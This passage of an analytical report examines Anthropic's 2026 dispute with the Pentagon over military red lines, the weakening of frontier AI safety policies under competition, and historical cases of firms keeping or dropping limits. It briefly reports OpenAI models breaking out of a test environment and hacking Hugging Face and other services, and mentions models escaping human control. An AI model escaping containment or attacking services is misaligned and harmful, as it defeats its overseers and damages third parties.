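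The quarrel also became public. In the January memo requiring "any lawful use" terms, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to replace "Utopian Idealism" with realism. Amodei published a long essay that month calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February.

### 24 to 28 February 2026

On Tuesday 24 February, Amodei met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions.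 The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation implied that Claude was a danger to national security, while using the Act implied that it was essential.

On Thursday 26 February, Amodei said in a public statement that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access Hegseth wanted. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to particular operations.

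The same week, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each one fear that the others would give in. This could work, they said, only if none of the companies knew where the others stood. They asked their own managers to refuse the uses that Anthropic had refused. The Army had put similar pressure on ITT in 1945, when it warned the company that it might be the only one not cooperating. The AI companies' employees at least knew what was happening, unlike the telegraph companies' customers and most of their staff. But they had no power over contracts, and both Google and OpenAI signed contracts with the Pentagon.

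At 3:47 p.m. on Friday 27 February, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and accused the company of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the military. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out and threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even on unrelated work. Several agencies began cutting off Claude that day.

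On Saturday 28 February, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran.

### Claude in the Iran war

The military was still using Claude when the war began, because the ban allowed months to replace it. The Wall Street Journal soon reported that the command running the strikes used it to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. In April, Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* still described Claude as being used in the conflict. According to Fox News, the military has confirmed that it uses advanced AI tools in the war and says that humans make the final decisions.

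None of this would have broken Anthropic's terms. Its red lines allow Claude to suggest targets if a person decides whether to attack, and they do not cover surveillance of foreigners. There is no public evidence that the military crossed either line, but Anthropic would struggle to find out because it cannot read the Pentagon's requests.

### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. Lawfare knew of only one earlier public use of either law he invoked. They sound alike but differ in ways that later decided the lawsuits:

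| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Information technology more widely |
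| Where Anthropic sued | Federal court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |

Michael had given the reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that Anthropic's terms amounted to a veto, and that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. But on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed, Michael emailed Amodei new contract wording and said "I think we are very close here."

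Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Lin suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the section 3252 designation. On 8 April, the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation. According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war.

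### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for speaking publicly. Michael had written in his memo that Anthropic's statements to the press increased the risk, and Hegseth had called the company arrogant. The government argued that it would have reached the same view if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin did not believe this, because the Pentagon had accepted the same two restrictions for about two years without calling them a risk. The Pentagon's lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what its contract allowed, in which case accepting the contract would not have removed the risk.

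Lin also held that the designation did not fit section 3252. She concluded that Congress wrote that law to stop covert sabotage, and that a supplier that openly insists on contract terms is not a saboteur. The government had dropped its early claim that Anthropic could shut Claude off during an operation. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before use. The government still feared that a future version might contain hidden changes. Lin replied that many other software suppliers could also make hidden changes to their products.

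The Pentagon had made procedural mistakes too. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, though the regulations assign it to the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth's notices to Congress did not discuss milder measures, although the law requires them to. Government lawyers conceded that he had no legal basis for ordering contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

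Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude or accept Anthropic's terms, and it remained free to choose another supplier. She rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### The appeals court's ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote for the majority that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the dispute over the operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

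The case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Katsas read it as controlling something skilfully, with or without a bad motive. He assumed that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." He did not think the lack of an off switch decided the case, because the military would need new versions of Claude and Anthropic would train its own values into each one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his warning about overly constrained models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

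Part of this reasoning is open to doubt. One of the refusals that government lawyers cited in Lin's court involved the ordinary commercial Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with officials to fix the problem. The two red lines were contract terms that Anthropic could not enforce inside the Pentagon's systems. Katsas's point about future versions was stronger, because training can change a model's behaviour in ways that a customer's tests miss.

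Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so covers only deliberate subversion by deceptive means. In her view, Congress did not intend the law for a contractor that honestly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade group, had supported Anthropic in court. Its *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) similarly objects that the majority's reading would let the Pentagon treat an ordinary licence restriction as a security threat if the supplier can enforce it.

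The two courts applied different definitions of risk, so their findings on it do not really contradict each other. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. They do disagree about why the government acted. Lin thought it was punishing Anthropic's public criticism, while Katsas thought it was responding to the company's refusal of a contract term. Hegseth's ultimatum supports Katsas's view, since he named the penalty for refusing the term and then imposed it. Michael's memo and the insults of 27 February support Lin's. The government could well have had both motives, but Lin's explanation better accounts for the ban on contractors' unrelated business, which did nothing to make military software safer.

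### What the dispute has cost, and what is pending

Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers had contacted it with worries. One partner with a contract worth millions a year had switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. By September the company said the designation had already cost it billions of dollars in business.

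These figures come from a company that is suing over the damage, and the largest forecast includes measures that Lin soon suspended. The government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen and that the company had kept its federal contracts. Lin thought her own order explained this. The loss is therefore uncertain, but surely larger than the $200 million agreement.

Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model it offered for defensive cybersecurity. Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials that month, and news reports said NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it. The government could find substitutes for Claude in general, but some agencies evidently did not want to go without Anthropic's newest model.

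On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) supports the company with evidence from debates in Congress about the threats lawmakers had in mind. Morse expects the full court to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November, and the designation under the 2018 law stays in force until a court or the Pentagon changes it.

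### Who should decide?

The Pentagon's case starts from democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and Congress can pass a law against any surveillance it considers dangerous. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* calls Anthropic's approach "reverse regulation", in which private firms set rules for the government on basic questions of privacy and security. Dow's president made a similar argument about elected governments when defending napalm in 1967. The argument is stronger for the Pentagon in one respect, because Anthropic's limits would apply to many future operations, including ones nobody had yet planned.

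Officials also worried that a commander could not stop in the middle of an operation to ask a supplier whether a contract allowed the next step. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier may criticise the government or decline its business, but should not keep control over lawful military uses of a product the military depends on. Thayer filed a brief for the government, but even a Lawfare column that called the designation a "gross abuse" advised Anthropic that its red lines needed refinement. A phrase like "mass surveillance" does not specify how many people an agency may watch.

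Anthropic can reply that it was selling a product whose weaknesses it knew better than the buyer did. An engine maker that says its engine is unsafe above a certain speed isn't making the air force's decisions for it. The comparison fits autonomous weapons well, since Amodei's objection was mostly about reliability. It fits surveillance less well, because Anthropic would object even if Claude performed perfectly. On surveillance, the company has to rely on its right to decide what it sells and on the argument that the law has not caught up with the technology.

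The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the red lines would have barely restricted it, and its real objection was to letting a supplier set any limit. That position is coherent and justifies buying from another supplier. Amodei had offered to help with the switch, and Hegseth had said other vendors were available.

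The case for going further than ending Anthropic's contract is weaker. Government lawyers argued that ending the contract would not have removed Claude from products that other contractors supply to the military. That is a real problem, but Michael did not mention it in his memo, and the Pentagon could have written a narrower rule for those products. The wider ban on doing business with Anthropic mainly increased the penalty for refusing.

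Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on military customers during the negotiations, but as of December 2026 it had kept its two red lines. The government threatened to override them with the Defense Production Act, but instead it shut the company out and turned to suppliers that had accepted its terms, so the red lines now restrict only what the Pentagon can buy from Anthropic.

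## Safety promises that depend on what competitors do

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards fell behind its models, and gave competition as the main reason. No official had asked it to weaken its safety policy. OpenAI had added a clause about competitors to its own policy ten months earlier, and Google DeepMind has a looser one.

### How a frontier safety policy works

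A frontier safety policy is an AI developer's plan for handling models that could cause a catastrophe. The developer describes capability thresholds, which are dangerous things a future model might be able to do, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. For each threshold, it lists safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers or security that stops thieves from copying the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The developer promises to delay training or release if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards for it are ready.

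The promise to delay makes the policy a self-imposed limit rather than just a description of the developer's plans. The early policies were voluntary, though GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them.

Safeguards take money as well as time. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring system needs about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. A competitor that doesn't monitor its models can use that computing power to improve them.

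### Anthropic's promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic put its own models at level 2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

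Anthropic planned to test a model every three months and whenever its effective computing power (a measure that also counts better training methods) had grown fourfold. It aimed to set the tests to give a warning while the model was still a sixfold increase in that power away from being dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided the warning would face another test after a fourfold increase, before it became dangerous.

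If a model set off the warning and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training. If further analysis confirmed that the model was close to the next level, training could resume only after the company had defined that level and put its security measures in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

This policy did not allow Anthropic to loosen its restrictions because of what competitors did. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it would measure risk without counting other companies' language models, to avoid a "race to the bottom". The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions after consulting governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as it could.

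Anthropic's board could also amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its mission. In October 2024 Anthropic added in a footnote that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Still, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

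### What replaced the promise

The rewritten policy took effect on 24 February 2026, the same day Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum over its military red lines. The policy doesn't cover those red lines, and no public evidence connects the two events. Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dates from July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

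Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. It argued that the danger to society comes from all developers together, so if one paused while the rest carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost quoted, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

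The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Alone, Anthropic will keep or improve its existing level 3 protections against known chemical and biological weapons. For more advanced models, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that the risk is under control, but says it "cannot commit" to meeting that standard on its own. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are "not hard commitments".

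Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report explaining whether its models' benefits justify their dangers. It may argue that its own models add little to the risk because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. If it relies on that argument when the overall risk is high, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must approve the report.

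A promise to delay survives in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that helps to double the pace of AI progress:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
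- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither situation is likely. Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A single careless competitor would rule out the second. Anthropic has therefore not promised to delay in a close race against a careless company, which is the race it says it is preparing for.

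Outsiders also have difficulty telling when a model counts as highly capable. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. Although that sounds close to the threshold, Anthropic's definition covers AI capabilities as a whole, compares the pace with the fastest sustained progress made without much help from AI, and requires signs that progress will speed up further. Anthropic decides whether its models meet this definition.

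The 2023 limit counts as narrowed, because the promise to delay now applies in far fewer circumstances. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks best. Any company has that freedom, so the clarification adds no commitment that outsiders can hold Anthropic to.

### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" threshold generally needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate ones.

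The same revision, in April 2025, added a clause that lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

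The last condition demands little if the competitor has almost no safeguards. Most of the protection comes from the judgement about overall risk, which OpenAI makes itself. An internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new framework better than the old one but says it "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not specify how certain it must be that its safeguards work.

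Google DeepMind was vaguer in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. It did not say how much evidence it would need, or promise to announce a decision to do less.

OpenAI has to keep its safeguards unless it can show that a competitor has changed the situation. Anthropic has to delay a highly capable model only if it has strong evidence about its competitors. The evidence will usually be unclear, and OpenAI's wording then favours caution, while Anthropic's favours going ahead.

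### A worked example

Suppose developer A is training a model that can do the work of its entire research staff, and does not yet have adequate safeguards. Developer B has already released a comparable model without any. The table shows what A would have to do under each policy.

| Policy | What A must do | What B's release changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Pause training until it has defined the next safety level and put the security measures in place | Nothing, except in an extreme emergency |
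| Anthropic, July 2026 | Publish an analysis of the model's risks, with no duty to delay | A can argue that it adds little risk, with approval from the board and the trust if the argument is important |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards | A can relax this requirement if it meets the four conditions |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Follow its recommended safeguards, if it decides to adopt them | A can cite B's conduct as a reason not to |

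Under Anthropic's current policy, A can continue only because B was careless. If B had released its model with excellent safeguards and no other company was close, A would have to delay until it matched those safeguards. A would also have to delay if B did not exist and A had a clear lead.

This outcome follows from Anthropic's reasoning, though it looks perverse. Delaying A's model protects the public less when people can already use B's dangerous model. The delay still offers some protection, because a second unsafe model would give attackers more choice and create another chance for a model to escape human control.

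### Have developers delayed anything?

No developer has publicly invoked a clause that lets it do less on safety because of a competitor. OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment it makes under its clause, so a secret adjustment would break the clause's terms. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made no equally clear promise, so outsiders might not notice if either did less on safety for this reason.

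Some developers have delayed training. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, Fortune (2026) reported. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Eleven days later it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. This stage of training rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, but the company stressed that it had not paused all research, training or products.

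Whether OpenAI followed its policy is debatable. The framework required a halt until OpenAI had specified safeguards for Critical models, but some training of Astra continued under the company's strictest security rules. OpenAI could argue that these new rules were the required safeguards, and that it had not confirmed the dangerous capability. A critic could answer that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported, just as the rule began to constrain the company.

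On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. He said no incident had prompted the delay, which would give the company time to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model acts as people intend). According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety work.

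Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. Anthropic will try this alone, but Amodei wants the whole industry to adopt a longer wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

The company's policy did not require any of this. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading 11 days earlier, closed almost 16 per cent higher that day. Many things can affect a new share's price, so the rise doesn't show that investors wanted the delay.

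### Is a conditional promise worth making?

Defenders of conditional promises think a long pause by one company would do more harm than good. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build the technology first. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other people's AI. He also warned that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

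They can also argue that a conditional promise is more honest. Nobody knows how to meet some of the standards that the 2023 policy foresaw, so a pause could have lasted for years. A board watching its competitors pull ahead might well have rewritten the policy then, in the middle of a crisis. By changing it earlier, Anthropic gave the public and legislators a more accurate idea of what it would do. Amodei now wants a law to block the training or release of models that pass certain thresholds without better safety and security. Such a law would apply something close to Anthropic's old promise to everyone, which suggests that he means what he says about collective action.

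Critics reply that a promise is most useful when it is hard to keep. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. Anthropic can't easily say that competition took it by surprise, because in 2023 it anticipated a race to the bottom and refused to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse.

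Conditional promises alone also can't guarantee that safeguards stay in place. If two developers each promise to keep their safeguards for as long as the other does, both can drop them on the same day without breaking their word. OpenAI's clause is better because a competitor has to release a dangerous system first. But one careless company anywhere in the world could still give all the others a reason to relax their safeguards.

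The dispute depends partly on how much influence a developer loses by falling behind. Amodei believes that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry by setting an example, and that this works best when it is in the lead. But he concedes that it also works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses that concession against the case for racing. If example-setting does work from behind, a company that pauses loses only some of its influence.

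Anthropic's November delay supports the critics on short pauses. The company accepted a delay of at least six weeks without waiting for any competitor to agree, though Amodei called the delay "substantial" given how close its competitors were. Anthropic has not shown that it could survive a pause of a year or more, which the 2023 policy might have required. But it could have committed to a delay of fixed length whatever its competitors did, as a middle option between an open-ended pause and almost no promise.

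## Conditions under which the limits gave way

In one week of February 2026, Anthropic kept two red lines that the Pentagon was threatening to override and narrowed a safety promise that no official had asked it to change. Whether a company keeps a limit evidently depends on more than the strength of the pressure.

The table compares the firms on other features that might explain the outcomes. It leaves out Dow, which never set a limit on napalm. The telegraph and phone companies had a legal duty to protect their customers' messages, but in practice their executives decided whether to honour it.

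| Firm | Limit | Form | Pressure | Substitute supplier | Legal cover | Secrecy | Who could change it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, 1915 to 1942 | No war orders; later, none for Britain | Owner's statements | Approach of war | Packard in 1940 | Not at issue | No | Henry Ford | First limit dropped in 1917; second held in 1940, dropped by 1942 |
| Junkers, 1933 to 1935 | Own control of research and patents | Owner's principle | Arrests, treason inquiry | Not needed, as the state could take the firm | None | Partly | Hugo Junkers | Overridden |
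| ITT, RCA, Western Union, 1945 to 1975 | Private telegrams | Law | Army request | None | Spoken assurances | Yes | In practice, a few executives | Dropped by ITT and RCA, narrowed by Western Union |
| DuPont, 1946 to 1950 | No nuclear weapons work | Reported vow | Officials in 1946, Truman in 1950 | General Electric in 1946, none as good in 1950 | Indemnity | No | Managers | Held in 1946, dropped in 1950 |
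| Occidental and Mobay, 1990 | No sales for chemical weapons | Company policy | Threat of compulsion | None obvious | Not at issue | No | Managers | Held |
| Companies A, B and C, from 2001 | Private calls and emails | Law | NSA request | None for their own customers' data | Official letters, later immunity | Yes | In practice, executives | Dropped |
| Qwest, 2001 to 2004 | Private call records | Law | NSA request | None for its own customers' data | None that satisfied it | Yes | In practice, executives | Held |
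| Yahoo, 2007 to 2008 | No surveillance it thought unconstitutional | Refusal in court | Court order, threatened fines | None for its own users' data | Immunity | Yes | Managers, until the court ruled | Overridden |
| Google, 2018 to 2025 | No AI for weapons | Published principles | Competition, politics | Several | Not at issue | No | Management | Dropped |
| SpaceX, from 2022 | No Starlink in weapons | Terms of service | Military demand | None comparable | Not at issue | Partly | Musk | Moved |
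| OpenAI, 2024 | No military use | Usage policy | No known official request | Several | Not at issue | No | Management | Narrowed |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Two red lines on military use | Contract terms | Ultimatum, designation | OpenAI, Google, xAI | Not at issue | Partly | Management | Held |
| Anthropic, 2023 to 2026 | Pause if safeguards fall behind | Safety policy | Competition | Several | Not at issue | No | Board, after consulting a trust | Narrowed |

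The leaders of every firm in the table could change its voluntary limits without outside consent. This made it easy for Google to delete its weapons ban, but Occidental and Mobay had the same freedom and kept their policies, so this freedom can't explain why only some firms dropped their limits. Control by one person seems mainly to make changes faster, in either direction, as with Henry Ford's reversals. Testing whether outside control helps limits last would require a firm whose limit an outside body could protect, and the table contains none.

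The other conditions do vary between cases. The best evidence for a condition is a firm that changed its answer when the condition changed, or executives who named the condition themselves. On that basis, the cases support the conditions in roughly this order:

1. Legal cover
2. War, or the expectation of it
3. Isolation of the holdout
4. Secrecy
5. Lack of a substitute supplier
6. A request that fits the state's declared policy
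7. An appeal from the head of state
8. A change of owner or leader
9. Revenue from the order

### Legal cover and war

The first condition was legal cover, which executives asked for. RCA's president wanted to hear from the attorney general, Company C wanted a written directive, and in 2006 one phone company wanted a court order. All three companies supplied the government. Company F did not take part because of concerns about liability.

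Legal protection does little to weaken some ethical limits. Yahoo fought the government even though the law already protected it from lawsuits if it complied, and Mobay refused a sale on the grounds that it would be unethical. The telegraph companies, however, started handing over messages before the first promise of protection in the surviving records, so the hope of protection may be enough to make a company give way.

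War was another condition under which limits gave way. Ford gave up his first pledge when the United States broke off relations with Germany, and accepted bomber work while the country was rearming. DuPont agreed to Truman's request a month into the Korean War. Companies A and B approached the NSA on their own initiative within weeks of the September 2001 attacks. War gives a firm a respectable reason to change its mind, because its managers can say they are applying the same principles to new circumstances.

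War makes an ethical limit harder to keep, but companies have often dropped their limits in peacetime too. The Army approached the telegraph companies four days after Japan surrendered. Google and OpenAI rewrote their policies with no war to justify the change. Anthropic, by contrast, kept its red lines after the United States attacked Iran.

### Isolation and secrecy

The clearest evidence that isolation makes companies give way comes from ITT, which refused the Army, heard that it might be the only company not cooperating, and agreed within three days. Occidental and Mobay refused together, and both held out. But Qwest kept refusing after the NSA told it that it was the only large phone company still doing so, and Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms even after xAI had accepted them. Companies A, B and C each agreed without officially knowing about the others.

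Secrecy did more to prolong the weakening of limits than to cause it. Qwest and Yahoo refused in secret to hand over customer data, while Google and OpenAI weakened their limits on public web pages. But SHAMROCK probably could not have run for 30 years if the companies' customers had known about it.

Secrecy can also hide whether a limit still exists. Biddle obtained OpenAI's contract amendment of 27 February 2026, which contains a section called "System Oversight". The government blacked out the whole section, so outsiders can't tell what control, if any, it gives OpenAI.

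### Why substitutes cut both ways

DuPont left Hanford in 1946, when General Electric could take over, and returned to nuclear work in 1950, when the government had no equally good alternative. Ford's refusal of the Merlin order had little consequence for him because Packard wanted it. These cases suggest that a company is more likely to keep its ethical limits when another company can do the work.

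The availability of a substitute also makes a refusal less useful. Britain still got its engines, and the Pentagon has largely replaced Claude. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) cites the Pentagon's chief technology officer as saying that 90 per cent of its classified AI workload had left Anthropic by September 2026. Anthropic kept its limit, but it now applies to very little military work.

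A firm that customers cannot replace has more power over the result, so it comes under more pressure, as SpaceX did over Starlink. But Occidental and Mobay had similar leverage and kept their limit. The availability of substitutes is a better guide to whether a refusal will prevent anything than to whether the firm will keep refusing.

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic does not fit well with the idea that a company faces less pressure to drop its limits when the government has other suppliers. Hegseth had other vendors and still punished Anthropic. He may have wanted to deter those vendors from setting their own terms, in which case having them gave him a reason to punish Anthropic.

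### The weaker explanations

Compelling Occidental and Mobay to sell would have been awkward for their government because it was campaigning against that kind of sale. The telegraph companies had a sharper conflict to point to, since the Army was asking them to break federal law, but they could not embarrass anyone with it while the request stayed secret. Anthropic's dispute was public, and the Pentagon said it had no plans for either of the uses that Anthropic barred, but this did not protect the company. A single case is weak evidence for a general rule.

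These cases give only limited evidence that an appeal from the head of state sways companies. DuPont's executive committee accepted the day after the date on Truman's letter, but Greenewalt had asked for the letter, and it may have been his condition for a decision he was already inclined to make. The telegraph companies had been cooperating for more than two years when Forrestal gave them assurances in Truman's name. In 2002, the NSA cited the president's authority in its letters but did not win over Company E.

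New leaders have both tightened and loosened their companies' limits. Carpenter withdrew DuPont from nuclear weapons work, but Greenewalt later resumed it. At Qwest, Nacchio's successor ended the talks with the NSA. A hostile takeover differs from a change of leader because the new owner buys or seizes the company in order to change what it does, as happened at Junkers.

Revenue from the disputed order explains the least about why companies gave up their limits. Dow kept making napalm although it earned little from it, and DuPont returned to the bomb business for a dollar. Anthropic kept its limits even though refusing put far more than its $200 million agreement at risk. A firm's wider dependence on the government may matter more, as the debts of Junkers's company suggest, but it is hard to measure from these cases.

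### A model with two suppliers

A small model with invented numbers helps explain why ITT could fail alone when the two chemical companies succeeded by refusing together. Suppose a government wants a product that either of two firms could supply. Each firm loses 30 if it refuses, and values preventing the resulting harm at 100. If both refuse, they have a 90 per cent chance of preventing the harm, which is worth 90 to each. If either supplies the product, the harm goes ahead.

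| | The other firm refuses | The other firm complies |
|---|---|---|
| This firm refuses | 90 − 30 = 60 | 0 − 30 = −30 |
| This firm complies | 0 | 0 |

If the other firm refuses, a firm is 60 better off refusing too, but if the other complies, refusing leaves it 30 worse off and achieves nothing. It is therefore stable for both to refuse or for both to comply, meaning that neither firm gains by switching alone. Two firms with identical values can end up at either result, depending on what each expects the other to do.

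If a firm thinks the other will refuse with probability *p*, refusing is worth 90*p* − 30, which is positive when *p* is above one third. This threshold rises with more suppliers. With three firms, any of which could fill the order alone, both of the others must refuse. If they decide independently, each must be more than about 58 per cent likely to do so. With four firms the figure is about 69 per cent.

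Officials can break a joint refusal by persuading each firm that the other is about to comply, or by raising the penalty for refusing. The Army's representatives used the first method when they made ITT's competitors sound more committed than they were. If the penalty is 60, refusing makes sense only if a firm thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to refuse. Once the penalty passes 90, complying is better whatever the other firm does.

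If a firm that complies alone wins an extra order worth 70, the model becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm then does better by complying even if it is sure that the other will refuse, although both would prefer a joint refusal. Assuring each firm that the other will refuse therefore doesn't solve the problem. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that people who favour racing see AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, but argues that racing adds so much risk that it isn't in a competitor's own interest. Whether two AI suppliers face a problem of trust or a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much a supplier gains by complying alone.

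The model does not explain why a firm would refuse when it knows its competitors have agreed. Anthropic did this, and so did Qwest if it believed the NSA's claim that they had. Such a firm must value something besides preventing the harm, such as not taking part in it, its staff's loyalty or its reputation with customers. If that is worth 40 to the firm, refusing alone leaves it 10 better off than agreeing. A limit supported this way doesn't depend on what competitors do.

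### More competitors and more information

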